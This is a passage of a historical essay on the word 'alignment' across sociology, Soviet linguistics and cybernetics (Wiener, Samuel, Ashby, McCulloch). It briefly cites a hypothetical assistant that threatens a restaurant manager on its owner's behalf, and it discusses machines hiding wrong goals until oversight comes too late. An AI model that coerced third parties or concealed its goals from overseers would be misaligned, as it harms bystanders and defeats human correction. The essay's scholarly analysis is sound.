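One apology can serve both purposes. The colleague has arrived at a locked meeting room, and the user rings him and says, "I'm so sorry. I should have told you myself, and you've lost a whole morning." Until she rang, he didn't know what to do next, because he couldn't tell whether she had forgotten him, was avoiding him or had dropped their project. He learns from her apology that she made a mistake and still wants to meet, so he can say that these things happen and suggest Monday. Their interpersonal alignment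 is restored because each again knows what the other is doing.

The words "I should have told you" provide the socio-cultural alignment. The user cannot undo his wasted morning, and her conduct still falls short of what people in an office expect, but by calling it a failure she confirms that the norm applies and that she accepts it. If she had said nothing and he had let it pass, both might have begun to wonder whether people in their office still had to announce cancellations. An excuse, such as blaming the assistant, would also have left the norm in place. A justification would have appealed to an exception to the norm, namely that nobody has to miss a hospital appointment for a meeting.

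Either kind of alignment can happen without the other. The colleague may accept the apology, preserving the norm, but still refuse to work with her again, so the joint action ends. Or she may not apologise, and he may carry on with the project because he needs her signature.

Later sociologists have questioned how orderly this process is. *Cooperative Accounts* criticises the usual view that the offender offers an account and the injured party judges it. The two often work out the account together, and sometimes the injured party supplies it, as the colleague would if he said, "I expect it was that new calendar software." *Resisting Alignment* (2015) objects to the assumption that accounts restore order, since people also use them to resist a norm or continue a quarrel. For example, the user could have told her colleague that anyone with sense checks the calendar before getting on a train.

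### Liberman's comparison with AI

In July 2025 Liberman wrote that the socio-cultural sense is "exactly what is now meant by alignment" in discussions of AI, though he added that this was only his impression. Some definitions of AI alignment come very close to that sense. *Alignment is one of six words of the year in the Harvard Gazette* reprints one by Isaac Kohane, who chairs Harvard's department of biomedical informatics. He describes alignment as bringing a model's outputs into line with "human values, expectations, and societal norms". Expectations and norms are also part of Stokes and Hewitt's account of alignment.

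Other AI definitions fit the sociological sense badly. Intent alignment requires only that a system try to do what its operator wants, whatever anyone else expects. Baum's assistant Adam, who threatened a restaurant's shift manager to get his owner a table, may pass that test, but his conduct is badly misaligned in Stokes and Hewitt's sense. Schwerzmann distinguishes four senses of the word within work on language models alone, including a technical one from sequence modelling. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni include "alignment" among the AI terms that mix a narrow technical definition with everyday associations, in a paper whose abstract appears in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026). There is therefore no single AI meaning against which to judge Liberman's "exactly".

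Stokes and Hewitt's standard is also looser than anything an AI developer would aim for. It covers gaps between what people do and what others think "typical, normatively expected, probable, desirable", which can differ a great deal. In an office where most people cancel meetings without a word, doing so is typical but still rude. Developers of language models have a practical reason to distinguish the probable from the desirable. A model trained only to continue text already produces probable text, but that is often not what its users want, so developers train it further.

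The most useful comparison is with value-loading, because the five questions show differences that are easy to miss when both are called "alignment". The user who apologises to her colleague already belongs to the culture whose norm she broke. She names the norm herself, and nobody has to teach her that people who cancel meetings should say so. Stokes and Hewitt could take this knowledge for granted and study what people do with it. For Bostrom and others who worry about value-loading, the whole difficulty is getting an agent to acquire such knowledge and care about it.

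Alignment in sociology and in AI also changes different things. An apology changes how people understand an act that has already happened. If the calendar assistant deleted meetings every week and apologised well each time, it would be very good at aligning actions, but any AI researcher would still call it misaligned. Designers who load values into a machine want to change the goals behind its acts so that fewer of them call for an apology. Stokes and Hewitt mention intended acts as well as actual ones, and a disclaimer comes before the offence, but it usually prepares the listener for the act and seldom stops the speaker.

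People can argue about an office's standard in a way they usually can't about a designer's target. Blumer held that people have to judge whether a norm fits their situation, and that established ways of acting together last only while people keep confirming them. If enough colleagues agreed that travellers should check the calendar, the user would have helped to weaken the duty to announce a cancellation. Designers would be alarmed if a machine reinterpreted the values they had given it in the same way, because they could not easily tell whether it had found a better reading of those values or an excuse for ignoring them.

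Failures also come to light differently. For Stokes and Hewitt, misalignment consists of *perceived* discrepancies. Somebody notices a breach, and the people involved deal with it in front of one another. This works because most breaches are small and the offender will be around afterwards. *To err is human but to persist is diabolical* (2024) contrasts two explanations of how people police such breaches. They may respond to what the offender did, or to the stance she takes towards it. If the second is right, the user's apology affects how her colleagues treat her even though the meeting is still lost. Neither explanation would help with a machine that hid its wrong goals, because by the time anyone perceived a discrepancy, it might be too late for repair.

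Liberman's comparison therefore fits one part of the AI problem. Someone who calls a chatbot misaligned because it insulted a customer means roughly what Stokes and Hewitt meant by a mismatch between conduct and culture. But Stokes and Hewitt explained how members of a culture live with such mismatches, while AI researchers mostly want to know how to build systems that avoid them.

### Looking for a link

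Even an exact match in meaning would not show that the AI term came from sociology. Liberman looked for a citation of the sociologists in Yudkowsky's work and found none. He supposed that Yudkowsky had taken "alignment" from the ordinary vocabulary of intellectuals. That is plausible, but Liberman's search was small. He started from a transcript of Yudkowsky's 2016 talk at Stanford, which has no bibliography, and gave the other publications what he called "a quick scan". The talk also comes at the end of the period in which Jha and colleagues place the term's first uses, so it is a late place to look for a source. Yudkowsky may not even have chosen the word. The absence of a citation counts somewhat against an origin in sociology, but a proper search would have to cover the other people who were using the term by 2014 or soon after.

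Liberman's word counts can't fill the gap. In his first Language Log post, hits for "alignment" rose from 9 per cent of those for "results" in the late 1970s to 39 per cent in the late 1980s. Sociologists and AI researchers probably caused little of that rise. Biologists were then learning to align DNA and protein sequences by computer, engineers were aligning lenses and wheels, and management writers had begun to urge companies to align their technology with their strategy. The counts may also be unreliable. From 2005 to 2014 they show more hits for "alignment" than for "results", a word that almost every experimental paper contains, so they probably reflect how a search engine estimates its hits as well as what scholars wrote.

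Liberman only suspected that Dungeons & Dragons had spread the word, and the game may itself have borrowed it. A reader of Language Log remembered reading that the term came from *Chainmail*, an earlier set of rules for large battles between Law and Chaos, in which a creature's alignment indicated which army it would fight for. If so, the game's usage was at first closer to Goffman's sense of taking sides than to Stokes and Hewitt's sense of aligning conduct with a cultural standard. It became a matter of morals when Gary Gygax, one of the game's designers, proposed adding good and evil in a 1976 article, published the same year as Stokes and Hewitt's paper. Liberman could see no clear connection between the two. In the game, a chaotic evil sorcerer has an alignment just as a saint does, whereas an AI researcher would call a machine with the sorcerer's goals misaligned.

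## Statistical norms and social norms in Soviet mathematical linguistics

The social norms that Stokes and Hewitt wrote about can differ from a *statistical norm*, which is what is usual or probable in a body of behaviour or text. Hristova, Magee and Soldatic (2024), in *The problem of alignment*, use this difference to explain what developers do when they align a language model. They draw on Soviet linguistics, where researchers in the 1950s began to study language in terms of both rules and probabilities.

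### Linguists and mathematicians in Moscow

The group that Hristova and colleagues call the Moscow School formed in 1956. Its linguists included Pyotr Kuznetsov, Vyacheslav Ivanov, Isaak Revzin and Boris Uspensky, and its mathematicians included V. A. Uspensky, Roland Dobrushin and Olga Kulagina. The linguists followed Saussure in treating language as a system, and belonged to a tradition that also studied poetry, folklore and myth as systems.

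In a 1977 survey, Revzin listed five tasks that the group had worked on, none of which concerned how a machine ought to behave. Its members wanted machines that could analyse ordinary language, a compact device that could store and retrieve information, better ways of sending messages by telephone, telegraph and radio, an "automated typist" that would turn speech into writing, and machines that could translate.

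A few years earlier such a group could hardly have existed. *Ideas and Methods of Modern Structural Linguistics* (Apresjan, 1966) compares the earlier treatment of structural linguistics to the legend of Caliph Omar, who ordered a captured library burned because books that agreed with the Koran were useless and all others were harmful. Soviet officials had also condemned cybernetics as an "imperialist" science. They "rehabilitated" it in 1954, the year after Stalin died, according to *First Steps of Language Engineering in the USSR* (Pevzner, 2001). Mathematicians still had to be careful. In March 1954, the Academy of Sciences' Mathematical Institute discussed the draft introduction to a survey of mathematics in a "philosophy seminar", which was meant to teach researchers the right ideological principles (Slava Gerovitch, *'Mathematical Machines' of the Cold War*).

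Cybernetics then began to protect other sciences. *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak*, Gerovitch's history of the subject, calls the Council on Cybernetics an institutional "umbrella" and treats cybernetic linguistics as an effort to make the study of language an "exact science". Linguists who worked on translation machines or telephone lines could point to a practical purpose, and their formulas presumably gave hostile critics less to attack than a theory of culture would have. By 1964 the higher-education ministry had approved Revzin and Rozentsveig's *Fundamentals of General and Machine Translation* as a textbook.

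Sarapik writes that structural linguistics and semiotics, the study of signs, entered Soviet research quite comfortably under "the shield of cybernetics". But this protection had limits. The organisers of one symposium tried to extend it to more subjects than before, including a whole section on art. Critics attacked the symposium in the press, and half of the thousand copies of its abstracts were never distributed.

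"Moscow School" is a misleading name for much of the work that Hristova and colleagues discuss. They rely mostly on Mark Dolukhanov, Lev Zinder and Nikolai Andreev, none of whom they list as members of the school. Zinder's counts of Russian sounds came from the phonetics department of Leningrad University, and his paper *O lingvističeskoj verojatnosti* ("On linguistic probability", 1958) appeared in a Leningrad volume on the statistics of speech. Andreev, his co-author on *The Main Problems of Applied Linguistics* (1959), seems to have worked in Leningrad too. Linguists in Moscow were also interested in probability, and Vladimir Toporov wrote in the journal *Voprosy jazykoznanija* (1959) about introducing it into linguistics. But the ideas most relevant to the comparison with AI came largely from outside Moscow.

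### Probability and what a listener already knows

The mathematician Andrey Markov had provided the basic tool. From 1906 he studied chains of events in which the probability of each event depends on the one before, and in 1913 he applied the method to the vowels and consonants of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. Zinder's department did something similar for spoken Russian. Its researchers transcribed newspaper articles and recent fiction into 88,538 speech sounds and counted which sounds followed which. Within words, they found these probabilities:

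| Sound just heard | Next sound is a vowel | Next sound is a consonant |
|---|---|---|
| Consonant | .7449 | .2551 |
| Vowel | .0017 | .9983 |

In 1948 the American engineer and mathematician Claude Shannon published a measure of how uncertain a receiver is about what comes next. If the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, their *entropy*, in bits, is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

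A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. With Zinder's figures, the formula gives 0.82 bits after a consonant but only 0.02 after a vowel, since another vowel almost never follows. If sounds kept following one another with these probabilities, about 43 per cent of them would be vowels. A listener who knew only that percentage would have 0.98 bits of uncertainty about whether the next sound was a vowel. Knowing the last sound as well would cut this by about half, to 0.57 × 0.82 + 0.43 × 0.02, or about 0.48 bits.

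Pasquinelli (2026) points out in *Machine, organism and language* that Shannon's statistics of language helped to improve the capacity of communication channels without any reference to meaning. The Soviet authors used the same mathematics but paid more attention to the person receiving the message.

In a 1955 introduction to the theory of sending information over electrical channels, Dolukhanov explained that part of what a signal carries is superfluous, because the structure of the language determines it and the receiver already knows it from statistics. Engineers call this *redundancy*. In the example above, it is about half, since only 0.48 of a possible 1 bit remains. Redundancy lets a listener restore what noise has destroyed. Dolukhanov also held that structure and statistics depend on each other. The structure of a language limits which combinations can occur, but researchers discover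 that structure by counting the combinations that do occur.

Zinder had encountered the effect in tests of telephone equipment. Over a distorting line, listeners correctly identified the Russian *s* 66.6 per cent of the time when no other consonant stood beside it, 89.8 per cent when it was next to *f*, and 94.7 per cent when it was next to *k*. He first looked for an acoustic explanation, but came to think that a neighbouring consonant gives a Russian listener more information about *s* than a neighbouring vowel does.

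Words also help to predict one another, which Zinder attributed to two causes, grammar and meaning. Because of grammar, a Russian listener who hears *kholodnaya*, the feminine singular of "cold", knows that the noun will be feminine and singular. Because of meaning, "flag" is likely after "red", and even more likely after "On the balcony hung a red". Zinder thought that probability based on meaning was not strictly linguistic, because it depends on how people live. "To sit on the roof" was much more probable in Central Asia than in European Russia, and "glass frying pan" had gone from almost impossible to common in about twenty years.

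### Speech probability and the measurement of meaning

Andreev and Zinder extended Saussure's scheme to include these probabilities in an article published in Russian in 1963 and in English in 1964. They kept the distinction between language as a system and its use, but divided use into the act of speaking or understanding and the resulting text. They then added *speech probability*, which is how often each unit occurs in texts.

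Speech probability needs separate treatment because nobody can work it out from the language system. Vowels are 6 of the 41 speech sounds in Russian, or about 14 per cent, yet they make up 42 per cent of the sounds in Russian texts. English has 20 vowels among its 44 sounds, but they account for only 39 per cent of the sounds in English texts. Individual writers also have their own frequencies, although Andreev and Zinder quoted Markov's suspicion that larger counts might show all writers varying around one average set by the general laws of the language.

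Their article also describes how children learn to talk, and this passage bears on alignment more directly than anything Hristova and colleagues take from the article. A child learns the main rules of her language fairly soon, but its probabilities more slowly and less exactly. She needs long contact with many people before her speech has a statistical structure that leads those around her to stop correcting her. At that point, Andreev and Zinder wrote, her own system of speech probabilities properly corresponds to the national one.

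In this passage a statistical norm is also a social norm, because other people enforce it. The child does nearly all the adjusting, as the machine does in value-loading. But the standard comes from usage and changes with it, as happened with "glass frying pan". Andreev and Zinder were also discussing a child who phrases things oddly, not one who says hateful things fluently.

American psychologists were meanwhile measuring meaning by asking people about it. In *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957), Charles Osgood, George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum had people rate words on scales between opposites, such as good and bad or strong and weak. The ratings give each word a position in space, and the distance between two words shows how far they differ in meaning. If *d* is the difference between their ratings on one scale, the distance is

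$$D = \sqrt{\sum d^2}$$

If people rate "cancel" 3, 4 and 5 on three scales, and "delete" 2, 6 and 5, the distance between the words is the square root of 1 + 4 + 0, or about 2.2.

Hristova and colleagues describe Osgood's method as measuring how likely meanings are to occur together, and see the lists of numbers that represent words inside language models as later versions of it. Both methods turn words into points in a space, but a language model gets its numbers from text, whereas Osgood got his from people's judgements. In that respect his scales look more like the ratings used in RLHF, particularly as people used one of them to rate directly what is good and what is bad.

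### From probable words to acceptable ones

Hristova and colleagues do not set out their argument in numbered steps, but it depends on four claims:

1. A language model learns from a large body of text which words are likely to follow which.
2. What is likely may be unacceptable.
3. Developers who align a model therefore lay a social norm over a statistical one.
4. Soviet research on structure and probability helps to explain how the two are related.

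The claim about learning is right for a model trained only to continue text. Hristova and colleagues rightly add that such a model predicts likely continuations in a particular context, so its output is not an average of everything it was trained on. But they mistakenly take *perplexity* to measure how well a model meets people's expectations of correct language. Their preprint, *The Problem of Alignment* (2023), likewise uses it for how little a model's outputs surprise people. Perplexity is 2 to the power of *H*, and it measures how poorly a model predicts a given text. For Zinder's vowels and consonants it is about 1.4, as if the listener had to choose among 1.4 equally likely possibilities. A model that predicts insults well has a low perplexity on a collection of them, even though insulting people is not socially acceptable.

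Their claim that likely words may be unacceptable is hard to dispute. Early chatbots shocked users with racist and sexist remarks that were statistically normal, since they followed patterns in the training data. Unlikely words are also often acceptable, as in most lines of good poetry. The artist and critic Hito Steyerl, whom Hristova and colleagues quote, says of AI models that "they represent the norm by signalling the mean". Her remark shows how easily "norm" shifts between its statistical and social senses.

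The description of alignment as laying one norm over another needs two corrections. First, developers also train models to say what is true, and truth is neither a statistical norm nor a social one. A popular misconception is probable, and acceptable in some groups, but still wrong. The preprint allows for this by distinguishing between outputs that are well formed, outputs that fit the world and outputs that are morally good. Second, RLHF changes the model's probabilities themselves towards what raters prefer, so "laying over" is only a metaphor. Hristova and colleagues recognise this when they write that the raters' work produces "a separate human averaging effect". A social norm enters the model as another statistical norm, one of approval, and a norm that only a few raters hold may disappear in the process.

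The appeal to Soviet linguistics is the weakest part of the argument. Zinder wanted to know why "flag" follows "red", and he found grammatical and semantic reasons. A racist sentence can have correct grammar and a high semantic probability, and nothing in his account marks it as unacceptable. Even the probability of "glass frying pan" depends on what people own, not on what they condemn. Hristova and colleagues connect the two subjects largely through the word "structure", which they use both for the rules of a language and for the rules developers impose on what a model says. Andreev and Zinder's example of a child whom other people correct until she talks as they do would have connected the subjects better.

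They also trace the development of language models "exactly to this tradition", but they document only a shared interest in Markov's mathematics and some ideas that resemble later ones. They themselves say that Osgood's research was unrelated to Zinder's, and they name no developer of language models who drew on Zinder or Dolukhanov.

### ChatGPT edits *Ulysses*

To see how an aligned model treats unusual language, Hristova and colleagues gave ChatGPT the opening of James Joyce's *Ulysses*, in which Buck Mulligan comes out with his shaving bowl and intones a line of Latin. They chose it over *Finnegans Wake*, which ChatGPT recognised too easily. They asked ChatGPT to "redact" the passage according to "the rules of textual output originally assigned to you", and then to list its changes. They repeated both requests on each new version until ChatGPT found nothing more to change or successive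 versions barely differed.

ChatGPT began by removing names and the Latin quotation, which it described as sensitive information. Mulligan became "Person A", then "Entity A", then "Entity" and later "Being", while his bowl became an "object". By the end, something "emanated from a location, in control of an element containing two sub-elements". Hristova and colleagues then asked ChatGPT to make this text read like literary fiction. One attempt featured a pirate captain, and others featured a spectre in an ancient forest and a phantom in a lighthouse. They also print "fantasy" and "sorcery" versions, which are identical.

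Hristova and colleagues conclude that the corrective measures applied to models flatten language towards a norm more than the models themselves do, but their experiment cannot show this. They asked ChatGPT to "redact" a text and left the word undefined to imitate casual use. In everyday English, redacting a document means blacking out names and other sensitive details, and ChatGPT did that. When they gave the result back with the same request, ChatGPT had little left to remove except the remaining specifics, so each round was bound to be vaguer than the last. They did not try "edit" or "revise" instead. They also did not run the same requests on a model without alignment training, so they cannot tell what that training contributed. They do not say how many times they ran the test, and they acknowledge that nobody can replicate the exchanges precisely.

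The final text doesn't fit their theory very well either. A sentence about an entity in control of sub-elements isn't probable English, and no social norm requires it. The result looks more like a failure of common ground over one ambiguous word, the kind that might occur between the calendar assistant and its user. In Clark's tangram game, a puzzled partner would have asked what "redact" meant, or the director would have said, "No, I meant tidy it up." Here neither side asked for or offered a repair, and the misunderstanding grew with every round.

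### Overlooked, but by whom?

Hristova and colleagues describe the work of the Moscow School as "largely occluded" and often overlooked by English-language writers. There had been suppression within the Soviet Union, as Apresjan's story about the caliph implies. But by the time Soviet linguists did the research on probability, they were publishing openly in academic journals.

Some of this work also reached English readers quickly. Oettinger (1958) reported on Soviet machine translation, referred to papers from a Moscow conference held in March 1956, and listed the contents of the first seven issues of an informal bulletin from a seminar on the subject. Andreev and Zinder's article appeared in English a year after the Russian version. But much of the work remained in Russian.

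Later readers seem to have lost sight of it. Pevzner, who had worked in Soviet language engineering since the 1960s, wrote in 2001 that few people, if any, knew the details of its development. Outside the Soviet Union, the work is therefore better described as "neglected" than "occluded", which suggests that someone covered it up. An AI researcher in 2014 could have read Andreev and Zinder on how a child's speech comes to match other people's, but would have had little reason to look for their work.

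## Purpose and regulation in early cybernetics

Norbert Wiener has found readers in AI, and most histories of alignment open with his 1960 warning. His interest in machines with purposes went back to the Second World War, when he and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Andrew Pickering traces a short essay by Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth to this project. The essay defined purpose for both animals and machines.

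### Purpose and feedback

Scientists distrusted talk of purpose because it seemed to make a future event the cause of a present one. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, avoided this problem by studying only how an object and its surroundings affect each other. They called behaviour *purposeful* if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final state in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. By this definition, a torpedo that seeks its target behaves purposefully. Although people build clocks for a purpose, a clock's behaviour is not purposeful, because its hands move towards no final position.

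They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague. Their more exact term, *teleological*, covers purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the difference between a result and a goal corrects the next action. Some purposeful acts happen too fast for feedback. A snake strikes at a frog so quickly that information about the frog's movements could not reach the snake's muscles in time.

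A simple equation shows how feedback works. Let *x* be the position of a device at step *t*, *g* its goal and *k* the strength of its response to an error:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + k\,(g - x_t)$$

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − *k*. If *k* is 0.5, an error of 10 shrinks to 5 and then to 2.5. If *k* is 2.5, the error becomes −15 and then 22.5, so the device swings further past its goal each time. Rosenblueth and colleagues described such swings in words and compared them to the movements of patients with a damaged cerebellum. These patients show no obvious disturbance at rest, but when they lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth.

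The equation works for any *g*. The 1943 essay explains how a torpedo reaches its target, but not who picks it. If the torpedo turned round and homed in on the ship that had fired it, its behaviour would be just as purposeful. In the essay, a person who reaches for a glass chooses the purpose and the muscle movements follow automatically, whereas a machine's goal is built in. Someone who calls a machine misaligned usually objects to its *g*, but the 1943 definition concerns how a machine pursues whatever *g* it has.

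### Ashby's law and the limits of survival

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby showed in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) that the number of responses available to any regulator limits how well it can keep to a goal. He called this the *law of requisite variety*.

Suppose that an unheated room would be at one of eight temperatures, from 14 to 21 degrees, all equally likely. A heater can be off, or it can be on and add 4 degrees. A thermostat that turns it on whenever the room would otherwise be below 18 gets these results:

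| Without heating | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater | on | on | on | on | off | off | off | off |
| Result | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 |

The thermostat has reduced eight possible temperatures to four, and no other rule could reduce them further. With the heater in one position, each result can come from only one starting temperature. With two positions, it can come from at most two, so eight starting temperatures must lead to at least 8 ÷ 2 = 4 results. In Shannon's bits, where *D* stands for the disturbances, *R* for the responses and *E* for the results, the limit is

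$$H(E) \ge H(D) - H(R) = 3 - 1 = 2$$

To hold the room at exactly one temperature, the thermostat would need eight settings.

The law assumes that different disturbances have different effects when the response is the same. A switch that cuts a machine's power is an exception, because it leaves the machine off regardless of what the machine was doing before. This one response can therefore deal with many different faults, if somebody knows when to use it.

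The law concerns how many different results can occur, not which are better. An air conditioner that lowered the temperature by 4 degrees could keep the same room between 14 and 17. By Ashby's measure it would regulate the room just as well, though people might find the room uncomfortable. Ashby used survival as the standard for good and bad results. In *Design for a Brain* (1952) he wrote of *essential variables*, such as body temperature and blood sugar, which an animal has to keep within limits to stay alive. The animal's physiology, shaped by natural selection, sets those limits. Ashby also built a machine, the homeostat, that changed its own connections at random until its readings returned to an acceptable range, which he had to build into it.

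In *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, the American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch credited research on homeostasis, the way the body keeps conditions such as its temperature stable, with showing that demands on a system can change its target value. Each such target is a single number, but McCulloch doubted that all of an animal's goals could be measured on a single scale.

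### Preferences that run in a circle

In *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets* (1945), McCulloch treated each purpose as a closed circuit of nerve signals. An animal that chooses one act has to suppress others it can't perform at the same time, so one circuit must inhibit another. If each circuit inhibits all those below it, the animal's goals form a *hierarchy*, with one goal preferred to all the rest. The wiring for such a hierarchy could be drawn on a flat sheet without any nerves crossing.

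McCulloch then considered an animal that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Its wiring can't be drawn on a flat sheet without a crossing, but six neurons are enough. He called the result a *heterarchy* of values, and held that such an animal was consistent in a way that no scale of values could represent.

The user of the calendar assistant could have preferences like these when only one Friday appointment can go ahead. She would rather see the client she has chased for months than go to the hospital, because she dreads the hospital. She would rather go to the hospital than see her colleague, because her health matters more than a routine meeting. But she would rather see her colleague than the client, because he is already on the train. For a utility function *U* to represent these preferences, it would have to satisfy

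$$U(\text{client}) > U(\text{hospital}) > U(\text{colleague}) > U(\text{client})$$

No numbers can do this, since the client's number would have to be greater than itself. This user therefore has no utility function that a designer could load into a machine.

The designer might reply that the user has made a mistake. Critics of circular preferences point out that they can cost a person money. If she has kept the client's appointment and will pay a pound for each change she prefers, she will pay to switch to the colleague, then to the hospital, then back to the client, and will have spent three pounds to end up where she began. This is a good reason for her to think again, but the designer cannot tell from it which of her three preferences to drop. Dropping the first puts the hospital at the top of her ranking, dropping the second the colleague, and dropping the third the client.

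Training on people's comparisons does not remove the difficulty. If the user compared each pair of appointments equally often and always answered as above, the reward model used in RLHF would fit her answers best by giving all three appointments the same score. It would then predict even odds for every comparison, even though she chose the same appointment each time she saw a given pair.

McCulloch wrote that research in aesthetics, economics and conditioned reflexes had found circular preferences under constant conditions, and that a single case was enough to rule out a common scale. He cited none of this research, so his paper is better evidence that a nervous system could work this way than that many do. A defender of utility functions could also count "seeing the colleague when the client is the alternative" and "seeing the colleague when the hospital is the alternative" as different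 options. This would remove the circle, but anyone who does it freely can fit any set of choices and predict hardly any new ones.

### Wiener's argument of 1960

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) turned from how machines keep to their goals to what happens when people give them the wrong ones. The article, published in *Science*, began as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959. Wiener first argued against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does.

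His counterexample was a program that played checkers. The simplest checkers programs gave fixed weights to factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, and chose the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviewed past games to find the weights that best fitted the games won rather than those lost. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer.

Wiener argued that a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it is doing it, even if people might in principle come to understand anything a machine does. Being able to stop the machine is therefore not enough, because an operator who lacks timely information does not know when to stop it. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he gets no feedback from them about his position. If the machine's action is too fast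 and irrevocable for anyone to correct, the purpose it is given at the start must be what people really want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener feared that armies would use war games to train machines for nuclear war, since nobody could give them enough experience of actual nuclear war. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, a machine might win on points and destroy the country. He also cited W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, an official from the factory where his son worked brings him exactly that sum as consolation for his son's death in the machinery.

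Another of his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, fits the argument less well. The owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He has enough time to count the bottles but, like the ataxia patient, he lacks information about his current state, and that could ruin him however slowly the machines worked.

Just before the famous sentence about purpose, Wiener gave a more general reason to expect trouble. He wrote that when two "agencies essentially foreign to each other" work towards a common purpose but communicate incompletely about it, the results will be unsatisfactory. This is close to Clark's view of conversation, in which partners check that they have understood each other before they go on. It suggests that people and machines could keep communicating about the purpose instead of having to get it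 right in advance, a possibility that Gordon Pask and other later cyberneticians explored. Wiener himself turned next to machines that act too fast for such communication.

He also compared intelligent machines to slaves. A master wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together, and clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. The slave is dangerous because he has wishes of his own, unlike the monkey's paw, which grants exactly what its owner asked for.

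### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in an extract reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are those its programmer specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer also specified.

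Samuel's reply is a good answer to Wiener's comparison of machines to slaves. Unlike a slave, a program has no interests of its own, so Wiener could not simply assume that a more intelligent machine would be less obedient. Wiener also exaggerated when he wrote that learning machines "most definitely escape" the complete control of their makers, since Samuel could still turn off his checkers program even if it could beat him.

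But the monkey's paw needs no will to do harm, because it only has to grant a wish literally. Samuel seems not to have noticed how much he conceded on this point by allowing that a machine can derive subsidiary intentions from its instructions. These can include intentions the programmer never thought of and would have forbidden. If a factory's machines are told to maximize productivity, for example, they may fill the warehouse with unsaleable bottles and bankrupt the owner. Wiener was right that people are bad at foreseeing what follows from a machine's goals, even though those goals come from its instructions, as Samuel correctly argued.

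Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) wrote that the subject was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later, the mathematician P. R. Masani, who was editing Wiener's collected works, asked Samuel to comment on a calmer paper that Wiener had written in the early 1950s. In his drafts, Samuel (1981) contrasted this paper with Wiener's later "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He agreed with Wiener's earlier view that machines were dangerous only as an embodiment of human stupidity.

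Wiener had worried about literal-minded machines before he wrote the paper that Samuel preferred. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* describes an article he drafted for the *New York Times* in 1949. The editor rejected two versions of it. In the article, Wiener predicted that machines would do what people asked, even when people should have asked for something else. This danger also comes from human stupidity, so he and Samuel were closer on this point than their exchange in *Science* suggests.

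### How writers on alignment cite Wiener

Wiener's 1960 article does not use "align" in any form. He wrote instead that the rules of a war game might not "correspond" to what a country wants, and that people and machines working at different speeds "do not gear together". Samuel once used "aligned" to describe Wiener, but in the sense of taking sides. In one of the 1981 drafts, he complained that Wiener had aligned himself with some gadget enthusiasts he had earlier criticised.

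The 2023 survey *Large Language Model Alignment* quotes Wiener's sentence about purpose in full and credits him with raising the concern. It then explains in its own words that a machine's objectives should "align with" the goals people intend for it. The survey credits Stuart Russell, not Wiener, with defining the "Value Alignment Problem" in 2014.

Gabriel and Ghazavi are also careful about what they attribute to Wiener, saying only that he "articulated a version of this challenge". They quote him less carefully. They write "cannot interfere effectively" where he wrote "cannot efficiently interfere", a minor change, but they also replace with an ellipsis his explanation that the machine's action is too fast and irrevocable to stop. Wiener gave this as the reason the purpose has to be right in advance. Without it, the sentence reads as general advice about machines, which is much less needed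 when an action can be undone, as when a user can restore a deleted calendar entry.

Wiener wrote about so many subjects that other fields also claim him as an ancestor. Bynum's *Norbert Wiener's Vision* credits him with foreseeing the ethical consequences of computers and automation in general. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) quotes another of his 1960 papers, where he again remarked that people expect a slave to be both intelligent and subservient. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) argues that the machine intelligence of the past decade is closer to his cybernetics programme of the 1940s than to the plans of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name.

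Pessimists Archive goes further and says that Wiener's concerns have "no doubt" influenced people who warn about AI today, but offers no evidence of who read him or when. On Less Wrong, a forum where people discussed the risks of AI, the post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* describes being "struck by the strong overlap" between Wiener's article and themes familiar from the forum. Someone who had learned those themes from Wiener would hardly have been surprised to find them there. The post doesn't establish what Russell or Yudkowsky had read, but it does show that people could know the problem well before they came across Wiener's version of it.

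Wiener anticipated the central problem of value-loading. He saw that a machine can pursue exactly the goal it has been given, that this may differ from the goal people meant, and that they may find out too late. He did not define "we" in "the purpose which we really desire", though it could refer to parties as different as the owner of a bottle factory and a country preparing for war. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), a book on religion, he placed the evaluation of human purposes within ethics. His 1960 article contains no method for putting a purpose into a machine or for testing whether it is the right one. In it, he advised people to develop their understanding of machines in step with the machines' performance, and to use their imagination to work out where new powers might lead.

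## Agreement through conversation in later cybernetics and computing

Wiener saw that people and machines may communicate incompletely about a purpose, but he did not say how they could do better. Other cyberneticians studied how two parties can agree on a purpose and how each can tell what the other has understood. Computer scientists later built some of these ideas into office software, where users could try them in practice.

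### MacKay on what a message does to its receiver

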